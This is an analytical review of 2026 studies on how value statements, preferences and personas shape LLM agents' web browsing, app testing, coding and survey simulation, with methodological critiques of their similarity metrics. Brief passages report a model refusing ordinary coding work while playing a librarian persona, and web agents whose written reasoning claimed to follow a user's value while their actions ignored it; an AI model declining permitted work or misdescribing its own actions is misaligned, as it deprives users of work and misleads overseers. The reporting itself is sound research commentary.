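In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built replicas of six websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Yelp, so that changes in adverts and recommendations would not affect the results. Four agents attempted 14 tasks, such as buying milk, booking a flight from Chicago to Singapore and picking a coffee shop to work from. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator, all released in 2024 or 2025.

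Each task came with a value, a preference or neither. If it came with one, the prompt introduced a 30-year-old user called Sarah, named what she values and defined it. The six values were universalism, conformity, tradition, frugality, convenience and innovation. Only the first three are among Schwartz's ten values. The six preferences were cost savings, vegan products, luxury, self-service, health and support for local businesses.

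An agent given a value has to work out what would satisfy it. For universalism, it could choose a local shop, an eco-friendly product or one that lasts longer. A preference is more concrete and often corresponds to a control on the page, such as a filter for vegan food. Some preferences hardly constrained the agents, though. For example, most agents treated a preference for self-service as satisfied because they were already doing the task online.

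Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept only the 427 runs that reached the final page, about 76% of the total. Of these, 220 included a value, 152 included a preference and 55 included neither. If the failed runs took unusual routes, leaving them out understates how much the routes varied.

### Comparing trajectories by pairs of actions

To compare two trajectories, the researchers counted each pair of successive actions, or bigram, and calculated the cosine similarity of the counts:

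sim(x, y) = Σ x_b y_b / (√Σ x_b² √Σ y_b²)

Here x_b is the number of times pair b occurs in trajectory x. A score of 1 means the two trajectories contain the same pairs in the same proportions, and a score of 0 means they have no pairs in common. The table compares each of three short trajectories with the first.

| Trajectory | Pairs of successive actions | Similarity to the first |
|---|---|---|
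| Search, filter, select | search–filter, filter–select | 1 |
| Search, filter, scroll, select | search–filter, filter–scroll, scroll–select | 0.41 |
| Search, select | search–select | 0 |

The last trajectory scores 0 even though both its actions occur in the first. The method also drops the details of each action, so filtering for nonstop flights and filtering for cheap ones both count as "filter". Two agents could therefore get a perfect score while looking for different things.

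The mean similarity was 0.17 for trajectories with the same value or preference and 0.08 for those with different ones. This suggests that the instructions affected which steps the agents took, but it does not show that they made those steps less varied. Showing that would require the similarity among the 55 baseline trajectories, which the published comparison leaves out. If the baseline similarity were 0.10, for example, the instructions would have made agents with the same value or preference more alike, whereas a baseline of 0.30 would mean they had become less alike.

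The comparison also uses all pairs of trajectories, with no stated control for the task. Suppose that similarity averages 0.50 for two trajectories from the same task and 0.05 for two from different tasks, whatever the instruction. If 27% of the pairs with the same instruction share a task, but only 7% of the other pairs do, the averages will be 0.17 and 0.08 even though the instructions have no effect. The real imbalance is probably smaller because the values are meant to suit any task, though some preferences suit only a few. For example, a preference for vegan products matters when choosing milk or a restaurant but hardly matters when renting a car.

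The 0.17 also does not measure how much one agent varies when it repeats a task. Six values, 14 tasks and four agents make 336 combinations, but only 220 trajectories with a value remained. Most pairs with the same value must therefore come from different tasks or different agents. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is also weaker evidence than it looks because the pairs are not independent. The 372 trajectories with an instruction form 69,006 pairs, and each trajectory appears in 371 of them.

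### Shortest paths, filters and badges

Agents given no value or preference took the fewest steps. They tended to stop at a cheap or highly rated item, and all their choices of milk and headphones were in the cheapest 40% of the range. *SimPersona* (Zanjani Foumani, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes web agents as often collapsing to one "average buyer". An instruction can easily widen this kind of narrow default.

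Agents given a value used more filters and compared more options. GPT-4o, for example, filtered flights by duration, checked the connections and weighed alternatives before choosing. Agents given a preference tended to follow a short, literal sequence of steps. In one headphones task, GPT-4o searched for "discount headphones", applied a price filter and picked an item.

The evidence for this contrast comes mainly from reading the agents' logs, and the step counts only partly support it. The table gives the mean number of steps for tasks with and without promotional badges (labels such as "best seller" or a red discount tag).

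| Agent | Value, no badges | Preference, no badges | Value, badges | Preference, badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 5.08 | 2.60 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.36 | 5.45 | 3.14 | 3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 4.55 | 3.40 | 2.67 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 4.86 | 3.83 | 3.50 |

Without badges, Claude Opus 4 took clearly fewer steps when given preferences than when given values, and GPT-4o took slightly fewer. The other two agents took slightly more. Preferences may have made the steps more literal without always reducing their number.

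The baseline comparison has a different weakness, because the prompts with a value or preference also asked the agent to report how it was thinking about the task and the user's value, while the baseline prompt gave only the task. That request may explain some of the extra steps, since an instruction to think thoroughly was enough to change how often two runs agreed in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues.

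The badges had a larger effect than the choice between values and preferences. With a value in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 5.86 steps on tasks without badges and 2.60 on tasks with them. These averages compare different tasks, since only six of the 14 had badges. Shopping also took fewer steps than renting a car, regardless of badges. But a regression that controlled for model and task type also linked badges to fewer steps. When agents bought headphones for Sarah, who was frugal, they consistently chose the first item with a discount badge, although comparable items without a badge cost less.

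Agents that take fewer steps have less room to vary. With four kinds of action to choose from, there are 64 possible sequences of three steps and 4,096 of six. Step counts still don't measure diversity, because every agent could follow the same long route.

The agents' written reasoning again does not reliably show which options they pursued. Some agents given tradition as their value wrote that they would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, but then filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Runs whose actions matched the stated value took 1.77 more steps on average than runs whose actions contradicted or ignored it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report that alignment between actions and the stated value accounts for 13% of the variation in step counts, but their test statistic, F(2, 424) = 6.53, implies only 3%.

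### App testers with nine personas

Companies sometimes recruit a crowd of people to test an app, because different people try different things. Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, tried to reproduce this variety with a system called PersonaTester. They labelled 1,500 records of human testing by mindset (sequential or divergent), strategy (clicking, core functions or text entry) and input habit (short valid text, long valid text or invalid text). Nine of the 18 combinations covered 95.4% of the records, and they used these as the personas.

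The table shows how three of them explored the alarm settings of one app.

| Persona | Mindset | Strategy | Input habit | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Sequential | Core functions | Short, valid | Switched off an alarm, changed its type and saved it |
| C | Sequential | Text entry | Invalid | Tried to save an alarm with invalid characters as the time |
| E | Divergent | Clicking | Short, valid | Went from a new alarm into the vibration and sound settings |

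Persona B's route exposed a bug, because the edited alarm could no longer be reopened or deleted.

Yu and colleagues used 15 apps with one task each and ran every persona five times per task for 20 minutes. They switched off the persona part of the same system for the no-instruction baseline. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the actions in both cases.

They calculated how similar the five runs were as follows:

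1. Turn each action into a short phrase, such as "click save button".
2. Use an embedding model called SBERT to turn each phrase into a vector of 384 numbers.
3. Combine the vectors with a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sequence in both directions, to get one vector of 256 numbers for the whole run.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity for each of the ten pairs of runs, and take the average.

Agents repeated their routes much more closely when given a persona. The average similarity score often approached or exceeded 0.9 with a persona, compared with 0.31 to 0.7 without one, depending on the task. Runs from different personas were far less alike, with scores from 0.27 to 0.67 between personas B and C, for example. That range is close to the one for runs without a persona, so by this score, rerunning the agent with no persona gives about as much variety as switching between B and C.

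The printed formula for the average divides the sum of the ten similarities by five instead of ten, which would double every score within a persona. This is probably a misprint, since Yu and colleagues describe an ordinary mean in the text. If the scores were calculated this way, the ratio between the personas and the baseline would not change, but the comparison with different personas would, because that formula correctly divides by 25.

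The scores also depend on the encoding. SBERT places "click save button" close to "click confirm button", so two runs can score highly without sharing any exact step. Under the method of Gebreegziabher and colleagues, two runs with no pair of actions in common always score 0. The 0.9 from one experiment and the 0.17 from the other are therefore not on the same scale. A persona that mostly enters text will produce many phrases beginning with "input", which could raise its score even if its runs visit different screens.

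Two checks suggest that the consistency is not just a product of the encoding. Twenty people with software testing experience watched recordings of the agents and rated how well the behaviour matched each part of the persona description. Average ratings ranged from 8.35 to 8.80 out of 10. The general pattern in the similarity scores also held when Yu and colleagues replaced the OpenAI models with DeepSeek models.

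### More repetition and more bugs

With each persona, the agent found between 29 and 38 crash bugs across the tasks, compared with 22 for the baseline. With six of the nine personas, it found more than 20 that the baseline missed, and with persona E it found 26. Since no persona's total exceeded 38, the agent with persona E found at most 12 of the baseline's 22 crashes and missed at least ten. The persona therefore led the agent to different parts of the apps and increased its total.

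More attempts usually find more bugs, so the fairest comparison for a group of nine personas is nine runs of the baseline. The personas together still found a substantially larger set of crash bugs.

The functional bugs, where an app misbehaves without crashing, show more clearly what a set adds. The personas found 11 between them, while single personas found from two to six and the baseline found three. Six of the nine personas did no better than the baseline on their own. Their finds overlapped only partly, and personas B, F, G and H would have been enough to find all 11. (Here the baseline's total is for one agent and the 11 are for nine, so part of the gap may come from the extra attempts.)

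An agent that repeats itself can reach more of an app if some states require several similar actions in a row. Suppose that one crash occurs only after three invalid entries in a row, and another only after three valid ones. An agent that types invalid text 20% of the time has a 0.8% chance of causing the first crash in three entries and a 51% chance of causing the second. A persona that always types invalid text is certain to cause the first crash but can't cause the second. If a second persona always types valid text, one run of each persona causes both crashes, even though each run is more predictable than the original agent's.

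Software testers have long used the same principle in a technique called swarm testing, which leaves some features out of each randomly generated test. Groce, Zhang and colleagues found that this improves coverage and fault detection, partly because some features prevent a program from reaching interesting states. For example, a program may fail when a stack, a list that grows with each "push" and shrinks with each "pop", gets too long. If every operation is equally likely to be a push or a pop, one ten-operation test in 1,024 contains only pushes. If a separate coin flip first decides whether each kind of operation can appear in a test, one test in four contains only pushes.

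Regehr points out in *Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out* that random testing could have produced any test that swarm testing creates. Swarm testing only changes how often different kinds of tests appear. Personas may work similarly, by making an agent often take routes that it could take without a persona but rarely does.

The text entry scores fit this account. Yu and colleagues scored how effectively each agent entered text. Personas that focused on text entry scored nearly eight times as high as the baseline, while those that focused on clicking scored 7% to 28% below it. Each persona concentrated on one kind of action, and some neglected another.

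Agents without a persona can also vary from run to run because they fail in different ways. In PersonaTester, the share of actions that had a valid and meaningful effect was 33% to 47% higher on average with a persona than without one. Some of the differences between runs without a persona may therefore have come from actions that had no such effect.

*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated shoppers, supports this explanation. It gave agents a shopping goal, with or without a persona based on a shop's real customers. With a persona, 90% reached their goal and about 10% ran out of steps. Without one, 79% reached it and 17% ran out of steps.

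Castelo and colleagues also took the agents whose decision to put an item in the cart differed between two versions of a shop, and sorted their sessions into four kinds of ending. The entropy across these endings is about 1.9 bits without a persona and 1.7 bits with one. The sessions without a persona were more varied partly because more of them ended in a failed attempt to add a product (13% compared with 5%), so a developer who measured only diversity would prefer the agents that worked less well.

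### Identity or search strategy

PersonaTester's personas mostly describe how to search. An instruction to enter invalid text in input fields is closer to a concrete preference than to an abstract value, and is very unlike "You are a 52-year-old nurse from Ohio". High similarity between runs may therefore show that the agent followed specific directions, much as steady questionnaire scores did for the personas with ADHD symptoms. Researchers could test whether the persona itself matters by giving an agent the same nine strategies as plain directions, without describing a tester.

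The same difficulty affects another experiment in which consistency and coverage rose together. Song, Wang and Martin (2026), in *PersonaFingerprint*, had agents browse ten websites as 15 personas. They measured coverage as the share of a site's page types, such as search results or reviews, that a persona visited:

coverage(p, s) = page types visited by persona p on site s ÷ page types visited by any persona on site s

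Coverage was 0.40 to 0.47 with a basic prompt and 0.64 to 0.70 with the full system. The agents' behaviour also matched the persona descriptions more closely, scoring about 0.85 rather than 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the full system also explicitly encouraged agents to explore several types of page and gave them a history of their actions, so the gain in coverage can't be credited to the personas alone.

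The personas in SimGym included a score for how deeply to explore a shop, along with price sensitivity and interests such as ethical sourcing. Castelo and colleagues also tried generic personas drawn from customers of similar shops. Agents with these personas predicted the real customers' reactions less accurately, but they reached their goals just as often as agents with the shop's own personas (90%). Agents seem to have needed some guidance on how to browse more than an accurate identity to complete the task.

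Differences in how concrete the instructions were may also explain why the two main experiments seem to disagree. If an instruction specifies which controls to use or what to type, repeated runs should differ little. If it names only a value, the agent has to work out how to apply it and may search and compare more before choosing. The web experiment included a nearly matched pair that could help test this, frugality as a value and cost savings as a preference, but its similarity scores combine all the values and preferences.

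A direct test would have one agent repeat the same task many times with each of three prompts: one that mentions frugality, one that mentions cost savings and one that mentions neither. The rest of the prompt would stay the same, since even the story around a task can affect an agent's behaviour. The test would also need longer tasks, because the web agents averaged fewer than seven steps and a coding agent given a value statement might take far more.

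## Coding agents working under value statements

A coding agent can work on one program for hours, so a value statement can influence far more choices than when an agent buys headphones. Many of those choices, such as which algorithm to use, are visible in the code. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 six programming tasks under six sets of instructions. Four sets each stated one of the higher-order Schwartz values, and two were controls. One control was a placebo, a text of similar length unrelated to the task, which most of the experiments described so far lacked. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 360 runs.

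### Fifteen sessions on one solver

The agent's job was to improve a solver, which is a program that produces solutions to a task. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, and a session went as follows:

1. Software restores the workspace to the last saved version and reloads the instruction file, which contains the value statement, safety rules and a pointer to the task.
2. The agent, which has no memory of earlier sessions, reads a log of what they changed.
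3. It chooses the one change that "most advances your values".
4. It makes the change and tests the solver on practice cases.
5. It records what it changed, why it preferred that change to the alternatives, and what part its values played.
6. It saves its work. Anything unsaved disappears before the next session.

The instructions stay fixed while the code accumulates, so an algorithm chosen in the second session can affect the other thirteen. The average cost of a run ranges from $20 to $32, depending on the task and the statement.

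The polygon task comes from a programming contest. The solver has two seconds to draw a shape with horizontal and vertical sides that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. The other tasks are packing circles into a square, judging whether two records describe the same product, playing the sliding-tile game 2048, finding formulas to fit data (symbolic regression), and playing a version of Tetris with only two kinds of piece.

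### The statements and the controls

Each value statement had three bullet points and 133 to 137 words. Under openness, the agent was to "never commit to a single line of attack" and to prefer a rewrite or a different algorithm to a small adjustment. Under conservation, it was to take the smallest, best-tested step and prefer proven approaches to new ones. Under self-enhancement, it was to beat the record others had set. Under self-transcendence, it was to write code that a person could follow, apply one rule to every case, and use no more than its share of the machine's resources.

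These statements are as much instructions about how to program as they are values. They are more like the search strategies in the app-testing personas than like "You value Stimulation", so an effect of the openness statement may not be due to openness in Schwartz's sense.

The placebo used the same three-bullet format to praise evening light, birdsong and winter coastlines. The other control was a single sentence, "You do not have any inherent values." This is not quite a no-instruction baseline, because the sentence is about values and the agent still had to choose the change that best advanced its values. The placebo agents had an equally odd task, because they had to improve a Tetris program based on values unrelated to software. Neither control is clean, which is a good reason to compare the value statements with both.

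### Held-out scores and Cliff's delta

After each run, a separate program scored the solver on cases the agent had never seen. In circle packing, for example, the agent practised on odd numbers of circles from 27 to 99, and the final test used even numbers from 26 to 100. A solver that fitted only the practice cases would do badly on the test.

Liang and colleagues compared conditions with Cliff's delta. It takes every possible pair of one run with the value statement and one run without, and counts which has the higher final score:

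δ = (pairs won − pairs lost) / all pairs

Comparing ten runs with the statement to ten without it gives 100 pairs. If the runs with the statement win 80 and lose 20, δ is +0.60. A δ of +1 means the worst run with the statement beat the best run without it, and 0 means wins and losses balance. Before pooling the tasks, the researchers put each task's scores on a common scale. The table shows δ relative to the no-values agents.

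| Task | Openness | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | +0.60 | −0.64 | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| Circle packing | +0.60 | −0.24 | +0.12 | +0.56 | −0.26 |
| Product matching | +0.28 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.64 | +0.26 |
| 2048 | −0.10 | −0.46 | +0.20 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| Symbolic regression | +0.50 | +0.34 | +0.12 | +0.36 | +0.28 |
| Tetris | +0.38 | −0.14 | +0.30 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
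| All tasks | +0.38 | −0.27 | +0.08 | −0.16 | −0.06 |

In the pooled results, an openness run beats a no-values run in about 69% of pairs, and a conservation run does so in about 37%. Both differences are statistically significant (p below 0.001 and p = 0.003). The self-transcendence result (p = 0.043) would not remain significant after correction for five comparisons. The other two differences are well within what chance would produce.

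Because δ uses only the order of the scores, it can rank conditions differently than their averages do. In symbolic regression, the self-transcendence runs scored higher than the no-values runs in most pairwise comparisons but had the lowest average score of any condition.

The difference between opposite values is larger. Agents given openness statements outscored those given conservation statements (pooled δ = +0.58), and on the polygon task every openness run outscored every conservation run. Agents given self-enhancement statements outscored those given self-transcendence statements (δ = +0.24), mostly because the self-transcendence agents did very badly on 2048. Their instruction to take no more than a fair share of the machine may have hurt a solver that needed all its computing time, though nobody tested this explanation.

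The placebo's small pooled effect suggests that merely having a value-like text in the file changed scores little, but sixty runs per condition are too few to rule out a modest effect. The placebo's rough 95% interval is −0.27 to +0.15, and the lower end is as large as the measured effect of conservation. On 2048 alone, the placebo agents scored reliably worse than the no-values agents.

Comparing the value statements directly with the placebo avoids that uncertainty. The average δ over the six tasks is then +0.42 for openness, slightly higher than in the comparison with no values, and −0.16 for conservation, a little over half its size in that comparison. Openness therefore has an advantage whichever control is used. The evidence against conservation is weaker, and is strongest on the polygon task (δ = −0.80).

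### Size and complexity of the code

The openness agents wrote much longer programs. The table gives the average number of lines of code in the final solver.

| Task | No values | Placebo | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 949 | 869 | 1,771 | 395 |
| Circle packing | 958 | 952 | 1,541 | 832 |
| Product matching | 507 | 2,182 | 1,128 | 506 |
| 2048 | 306 | 278 | 438 | 208 |
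| Symbolic regression | 1,053 | 1,086 | 2,022 | 890 |
| Tetris | 270 | 254 | 402 | 197 |

Openness solvers were 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as no-values solvers. Conservation solvers were shorter on every task, although by only one line in product matching. The placebo solvers were within 10% of the no-values length on five tasks. In product matching they were four times as long, but that difference is not statistically reliable and their code had only slightly more branches, so a few long, simple programs probably raised the average.

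Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, followed a similar pattern. On the polygon task, it averaged 1,112 for agents given openness values, 550 for agents given no values and 210 for agents given conservation values.

Longer solvers also tended to score higher. Within a task, the rank correlation with score averaged 0.29 for solver length, 0.11 for the cost of the run and about zero for its duration. The correlation between length and score was 0.54 on the polygon task and absent on 2048. An agent that finds a better method may need more lines to implement it, so the correlation does not show that adding code helps.

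Like the web agents' step counts, these figures do not measure diversity.

### Search methods on the polygon task

Liang and colleagues had language models review the solvers and sort them by search method. Some polygon solvers divide the map into columns and choose an interval of each column to enclose. Others search over arbitrary connected groups of cells, or use a graph cut, a technique that finds the boundary with the lowest total weight between the cells to keep and those to leave out. Considering only shapes built from column intervals makes the search easier but excludes some good polygons.

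All ten solvers in the openness condition used free-cell or graph-cut search, while all ten in the conservation condition used only columns. The other conditions produced a mixture. Wherever both approaches occurred under the same instructions, the solvers with free-cell or graph-cut search scored higher on average.

Under one statement every agent chose columns, under the other none did, and the two sets pooled are evenly split. The personas that always answer Paris or Tokyo show the same pattern. If the agents given no values were among those that produced a mixture, then both statements narrowed the choice, even the one that told the agent to keep several approaches open.

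An agent whose ten runs all matched might still choose the other approach up to a quarter of the time. Each label also covers two methods, so solvers written under the same statement could share a label but use different methods. A solver that combined several methods received only one label, with graph cuts taking priority, then free-cell search. The best polygon solver, for example, used column-based solutions as some of its starting points but would still count as a graph-cut solver, so the openness agents may not have abandoned columns.

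The statements had less effect on circle packing. Under every instruction, most solvers improved their packings with the same technique, which adjusts all the circles together through a series of linear approximations. To generate packings for this step, most openness solvers kept a population of candidates or recombined parts of them, but no final conservation solver did either.

The reviewers also classified the work in each session as exploring a new mechanism or refining an existing one. On both tasks, openness runs spent a larger share of sessions exploring and adopted more methods than conservation runs, mostly early on. The openness runs' final code received lower average maintainability ratings. The reviewers read the agents' logs, which recorded the role values had played, so they could often have guessed which statement an agent had. That may have influenced what they counted as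 exploration.

A value statement can lead an agent to try more options within a run and still lead separate runs to the same kind of solution. For example, if an agent tries five methods in each run and always finds that graph cuts work best, a developer who runs it ten times gets ten graph-cut solvers.

### Variation between runs

Liang and colleagues did not measure how much the solvers varied within each condition, such as among the ten built under openness or the ten built with no values, so their results cannot show whether any value statement narrowed or widened the overall range of programs.

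The closest available evidence is a test of whether solvers built under the same instructions resemble one another. The test compares solvers on 24 measures of their code, such as length, nesting and the variety of names, and finds each solver's five most similar solvers for the same task. With 60 solvers per task, about 15% of these neighbours would share a solver's instructions by chance. The actual share was between 23% and 38%, or between 19% and 29% after adjusting for length. The instructions therefore affected the code, although most of a solver's neighbours came from other conditions. The share would rise if solvers within each group became more alike, but also if the groups moved further apart while the variety within them stayed the same. It is also an average over all six conditions.

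Scores give another hint about diversity, but it differs by task. On the polygon task, the best openness run scored 1% above the average openness run, and the best no-values run scored 4% above the average no-values run. On Tetris, the gaps were 25% and 15%. Openness may have made scores steadier on the polygon task and more variable on Tetris. Scores are also an imperfect measure of diversity, because two different algorithms can earn the same score.

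In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a model's programs were when it repeated the same task. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve short coding tasks, five times each, with no persona or with a detailed biography, and compared the structure of the five programs. The biography of a minimalist engineer called Ron made the programs much more alike, by 1.11 standard deviations. The biography of a more thorough engineer, Maya, had no effect. Ron's biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', and the responses were 30% shorter, so brevity may explain the similarity.

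A third biography, of a research librarian, led the model to behave in ways the biography didn't mention. Twelve of the 60 responses contained no code because the model declined in character, and 55 included a disclaimer about not being a programmer. GPT-5.5, given the same biography, neither declined nor added a disclaimer. The same persona can therefore widen the range of one model's behaviour without affecting another's.

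Even without value instructions, models' code varies little, as does their text. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) collected 50 solutions to each of 1,000 programming problems from 24 models. By a Vendi score designed to detect different algorithms, the most varied model produced the equivalent of 4.8 distinct solutions, compared with 14.3 for human programmers, even though the human samples were typically half as large.

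Irrelevant text can narrow the choice of algorithm further. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) added personas, constraints and meaningless labels to short coding requests. One request was for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a task with at least five standard solutions. Without a label, 35% of programs used the solution that stores only the last few numbers. With a random identifier such as "id_12857" in the prompt, 68% to 84% did.

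Personas had mixed effects on the same request. The table pools 35 programs per persona from 15 model configurations. The entropies are based on the assumption that all unlisted programs used plain recursion, the remaining standard solution.

| Persona | Most common method | Its share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Storing the last few numbers | 46% | 1.7 bits |
| Junior developer | Storing the last few numbers | 100% | 0 bits |
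| Senior engineer | Storing the last few numbers | 91% | 0.5 bits |
| Competitive programmer | Storing the last few numbers | 40% | 1.7 bits |
| Computer science professor | Matrix exponentiation | 43% | 1.8 bits |

Most of this variety is between models. When Narula and colleagues repeated six combinations of task and prompt 20 times on each of two models, each model gave the same kind of solution every time, with or without a cue. The junior persona made different models agree with one another, but it did not reduce variety for a developer using only one of those two models, because that model's solutions were already all of the same kind without it.

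The effect of the random identifiers seems to conflict with the weak effect of the birdsong placebo, but the two studies measured different outcomes. Narula and colleagues recorded which algorithm a single answer used, and Liang and colleagues recorded a score after 15 rounds of testing and revision. Feedback from the tests may have corrected an arbitrary first choice. The placebo may also have changed which algorithms the agents used without changing their scores.

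### Less freedom, rewritten values and other models

Liang and colleagues repeated the 2048 task with a fixed engine, where the agent could adjust settings such as search depth but could not replace the algorithm. The spread across the six conditions was 1.81 when the agent could edit the whole solver and 0.70 with the fixed engine. They measured spread as the gap between the highest and lowest average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all final scores.

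If the instructions had no effect, six averages of ten runs each would still differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. The fixed-engine result is what we would expect from chance, while 1.81 is well above that. Liang and colleagues suggest that values matter more when the agent is free to choose its algorithm. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one game, and the figures measure how far average scores differ between instructions, not how varied the solvers were.

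The remaining experiments used the polygon task. In one, the agents could rewrite their own value statements in every session. The gap between the best and worst averages shrank from about 60,400 points to 20,400, because the openness average fell and the conservation average rose. The rewritten statements grew to several times their original length and became specific to the task. The agents may have replaced general values with notes on what worked, and such notes would tend to be similar whatever statement an agent started with. It is unknown whether their algorithms also converged.

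The wording of a statement also mattered. Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as rules ("You MUST take the bold transformation"), as outcomes to weigh, and as character traits.

| Version of openness | Average score | δ against the original | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 571,927 | | |
| Rules | 559,659 | −0.54 | 0.024 |
| Outcomes | 561,063 | −0.50 | 0.023 |
| Character | 566,676 | −0.30 | 0.095 |

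All three still averaged more than the no-values agents, which averaged 550,220. None of the equivalent conservation rewrites differed reliably from the original. The openness rewrites were about 40 words longer than the original, so length or added emphasis could explain the drop just as well as the ethical framing could. Still, if openness worked because the agent was obeying an order to be bold, a firmer order should have raised the score.

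Some sensible value statements did not help. A research agent drew two sets of values from papers on AI, including advice to measure before trusting a result and to reuse verified work. With either set, coding agents did slightly worse on average than with no values on the polygon task and on 2048, though the differences were not reliable. Liang and colleagues describe these statements as cautious and close to conservation.

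The effect of the value statement also depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet, the openness statement averaged 478,869 points and the conservation statement 393,062. With Claude Haiku, the two scored about the same, and the solvers barely improved from one session to the next. The openness statement favours bold rewrites, which can help only if the agent is able to carry them out.

### A trust-based prompt for debugging

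Some developers motivate coding agents with threats of replacement, and others with expressions of trust. *Trust Over Fear* (Wuji, 2026) compared the two approaches on nine debugging and code-review problems from one program of about 3,000 lines. The trust prompt expressed confidence in the agent's ability and judgement and included a five-step debugging method.

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 worked on each problem once with the trust prompt and once with no added prompt. With the trust prompt, it found fewer surface issues (33 compared with 39) but 59% more hidden issues, meaning problems the task had not mentioned (51 compared with 32). It also took 42 investigative steps instead of 23. Wuji interprets this as a shift from breadth to depth.

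The fall in surface issues is doubtful. The results table labels the surface-issue counts as totals, but one is smaller than the number of hidden issues, so the label cannot be right. In a second experiment, with five runs of all nine problems, the agent found more issues of both kinds, surface and hidden, when given the trust prompt.

| Average per run | No added prompt | Trust | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
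| Investigative steps | 27.6 | 48.0 | 30.8 |
| Surface issues | 30.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| Hidden issues | 38.6 | 48.2 | 42.4 |

The gain in hidden issues persisted but shrank from 59% to 25%. The fear prompt brought no reliable improvement. However, with five runs per prompt, the study could not reliably distinguish the fear prompt from the trust prompt on hidden issues (p = 0.249).

The sample is small, with one model, one program and nine problems. Wuji designed the trust prompt, chose the problems and classified the issues. The study did not include a placebo prompt of similar length. An agent told to follow a five-step method will probably take more steps whether or not the prompt expresses trust. The counts also don't show whether repeated runs found the same bugs or different ones, so finding more hidden issues per run doesn't necessarily mean more variety across runs.

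### Content and presence

The content of a value statement affects scores more than its presence does. The openness and conservation statements had the same format and nearly the same length, but they moved scores in opposite directions, and openness also raised scores relative to the placebo. The evidence is at least as strong for complexity, because openness lengthened the code on all six tasks while the placebo had little consistent effect. Both effects may have come from the statements' advice on how to program rather than from the values they described. Testing a statement that describes openness without mentioning rewrites or algorithms would help to separate these explanations.

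It is still unclear whether the content of a value statement determines if diversity rises or falls. If it does, the openness statement should have made the solvers vary more from run to run, and the conservation statement less. The polygon results suggest instead that each statement fixed the broad approach, and that which approach it fixed depended on its content. To test this, researchers would need many more runs of each condition, including the placebo, and a count of the different algorithms within each.

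## Simulated populations compared with people

Researchers who simulate surveys use personas to make one model stand in for many people. They describe each imagined respondent in a prompt, ask the model the survey questions, and treat the collected answers as a sample of the public. This costs far less than a real survey, and the averages can be accurate. *Position* (2025), which argues for simulation as a research method, cites a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects, after adjustment for measurement error.

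A model given personas can match people's average answers while its answers vary less than theirs. That gap alone does not show that the personas reduced the variety. Testing this requires comparing answers from people, from the model with personas, and from the same model without them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) has all three sets for a question about environmental priorities in a Korean survey. The entropies below treat every answer other than A as a single option.

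| Who answers | Share choosing option A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 0.90 bits |
| Model, no persona | 100% | 0 bits |
| Model as a Korean citizen | 100% | 0 bits |
| Model with demographic traits | 95% | 0.29 bits |
| Model with full personas | 90% | 0.47 bits |

The full personas produced about half the entropy of the human answers, but the model without a persona produced none. This result covers only one question. Because the answers are pooled across personas, the gain may come entirely from differences between personas. Most studies of simulated populations compare the model only with people.

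### How to measure persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use the term persona collapse for populations in which different personas give much the same answers. They sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, political leaning, hobbies and levels of the Big Five personality traits. Removing incomplete or impossible profiles, such as a five-year-old accountant, left 1,144 personas. Eight models played all of them, and for each persona they filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and wrote three self-introductions. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 Americans.

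Each respondent's 44 answers can serve as the coordinates of a point in 44-dimensional space. A population is then a cloud of points, and Xiao and colleagues describe its shape with three measures.

Coverage is the share of human neighbourhoods that contain at least one persona. The neighbourhood of person j is a sphere whose radius, r_k, is the distance to that person's k-th nearest fellow human:

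coverage = share of people j with dist(x_j, nearest persona) ≤ r_k(x_j)

Uniformity concerns how evenly the personas spread over the region they occupy. The researchers pick random locations in that region and the same number of random personas, then calculate the Hopkins statistic:

H = U / (U + W)

U is the total distance from the random locations to their nearest personas, and W is the total distance from the sampled personas to their nearest neighbours. If the personas are scattered at random, the totals are about equal and H is close to 0.5. If they are tightly clustered, W is small and most random locations are far from any persona, so H approaches 1. If they are evenly spaced, as on a grid, H falls towards 0.

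Complexity is the number of independent ways in which nearby respondents differ. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2^d in d dimensions. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates d from the distances r_1 to r_k between a respondent and its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / [(1 / (k − 1)) Σ log(r_ℓ / r_k)]

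A simulated population could have high coverage but little complexity. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a single curved line that passes through 89% of the human neighbourhoods, although its points differ only in their position along it.

### Eight simulated populations

The table gives the questionnaire results. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level the prompt assigned (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score on that trait. The trait gap is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the high and low personas divided by the standard deviation within those groups.

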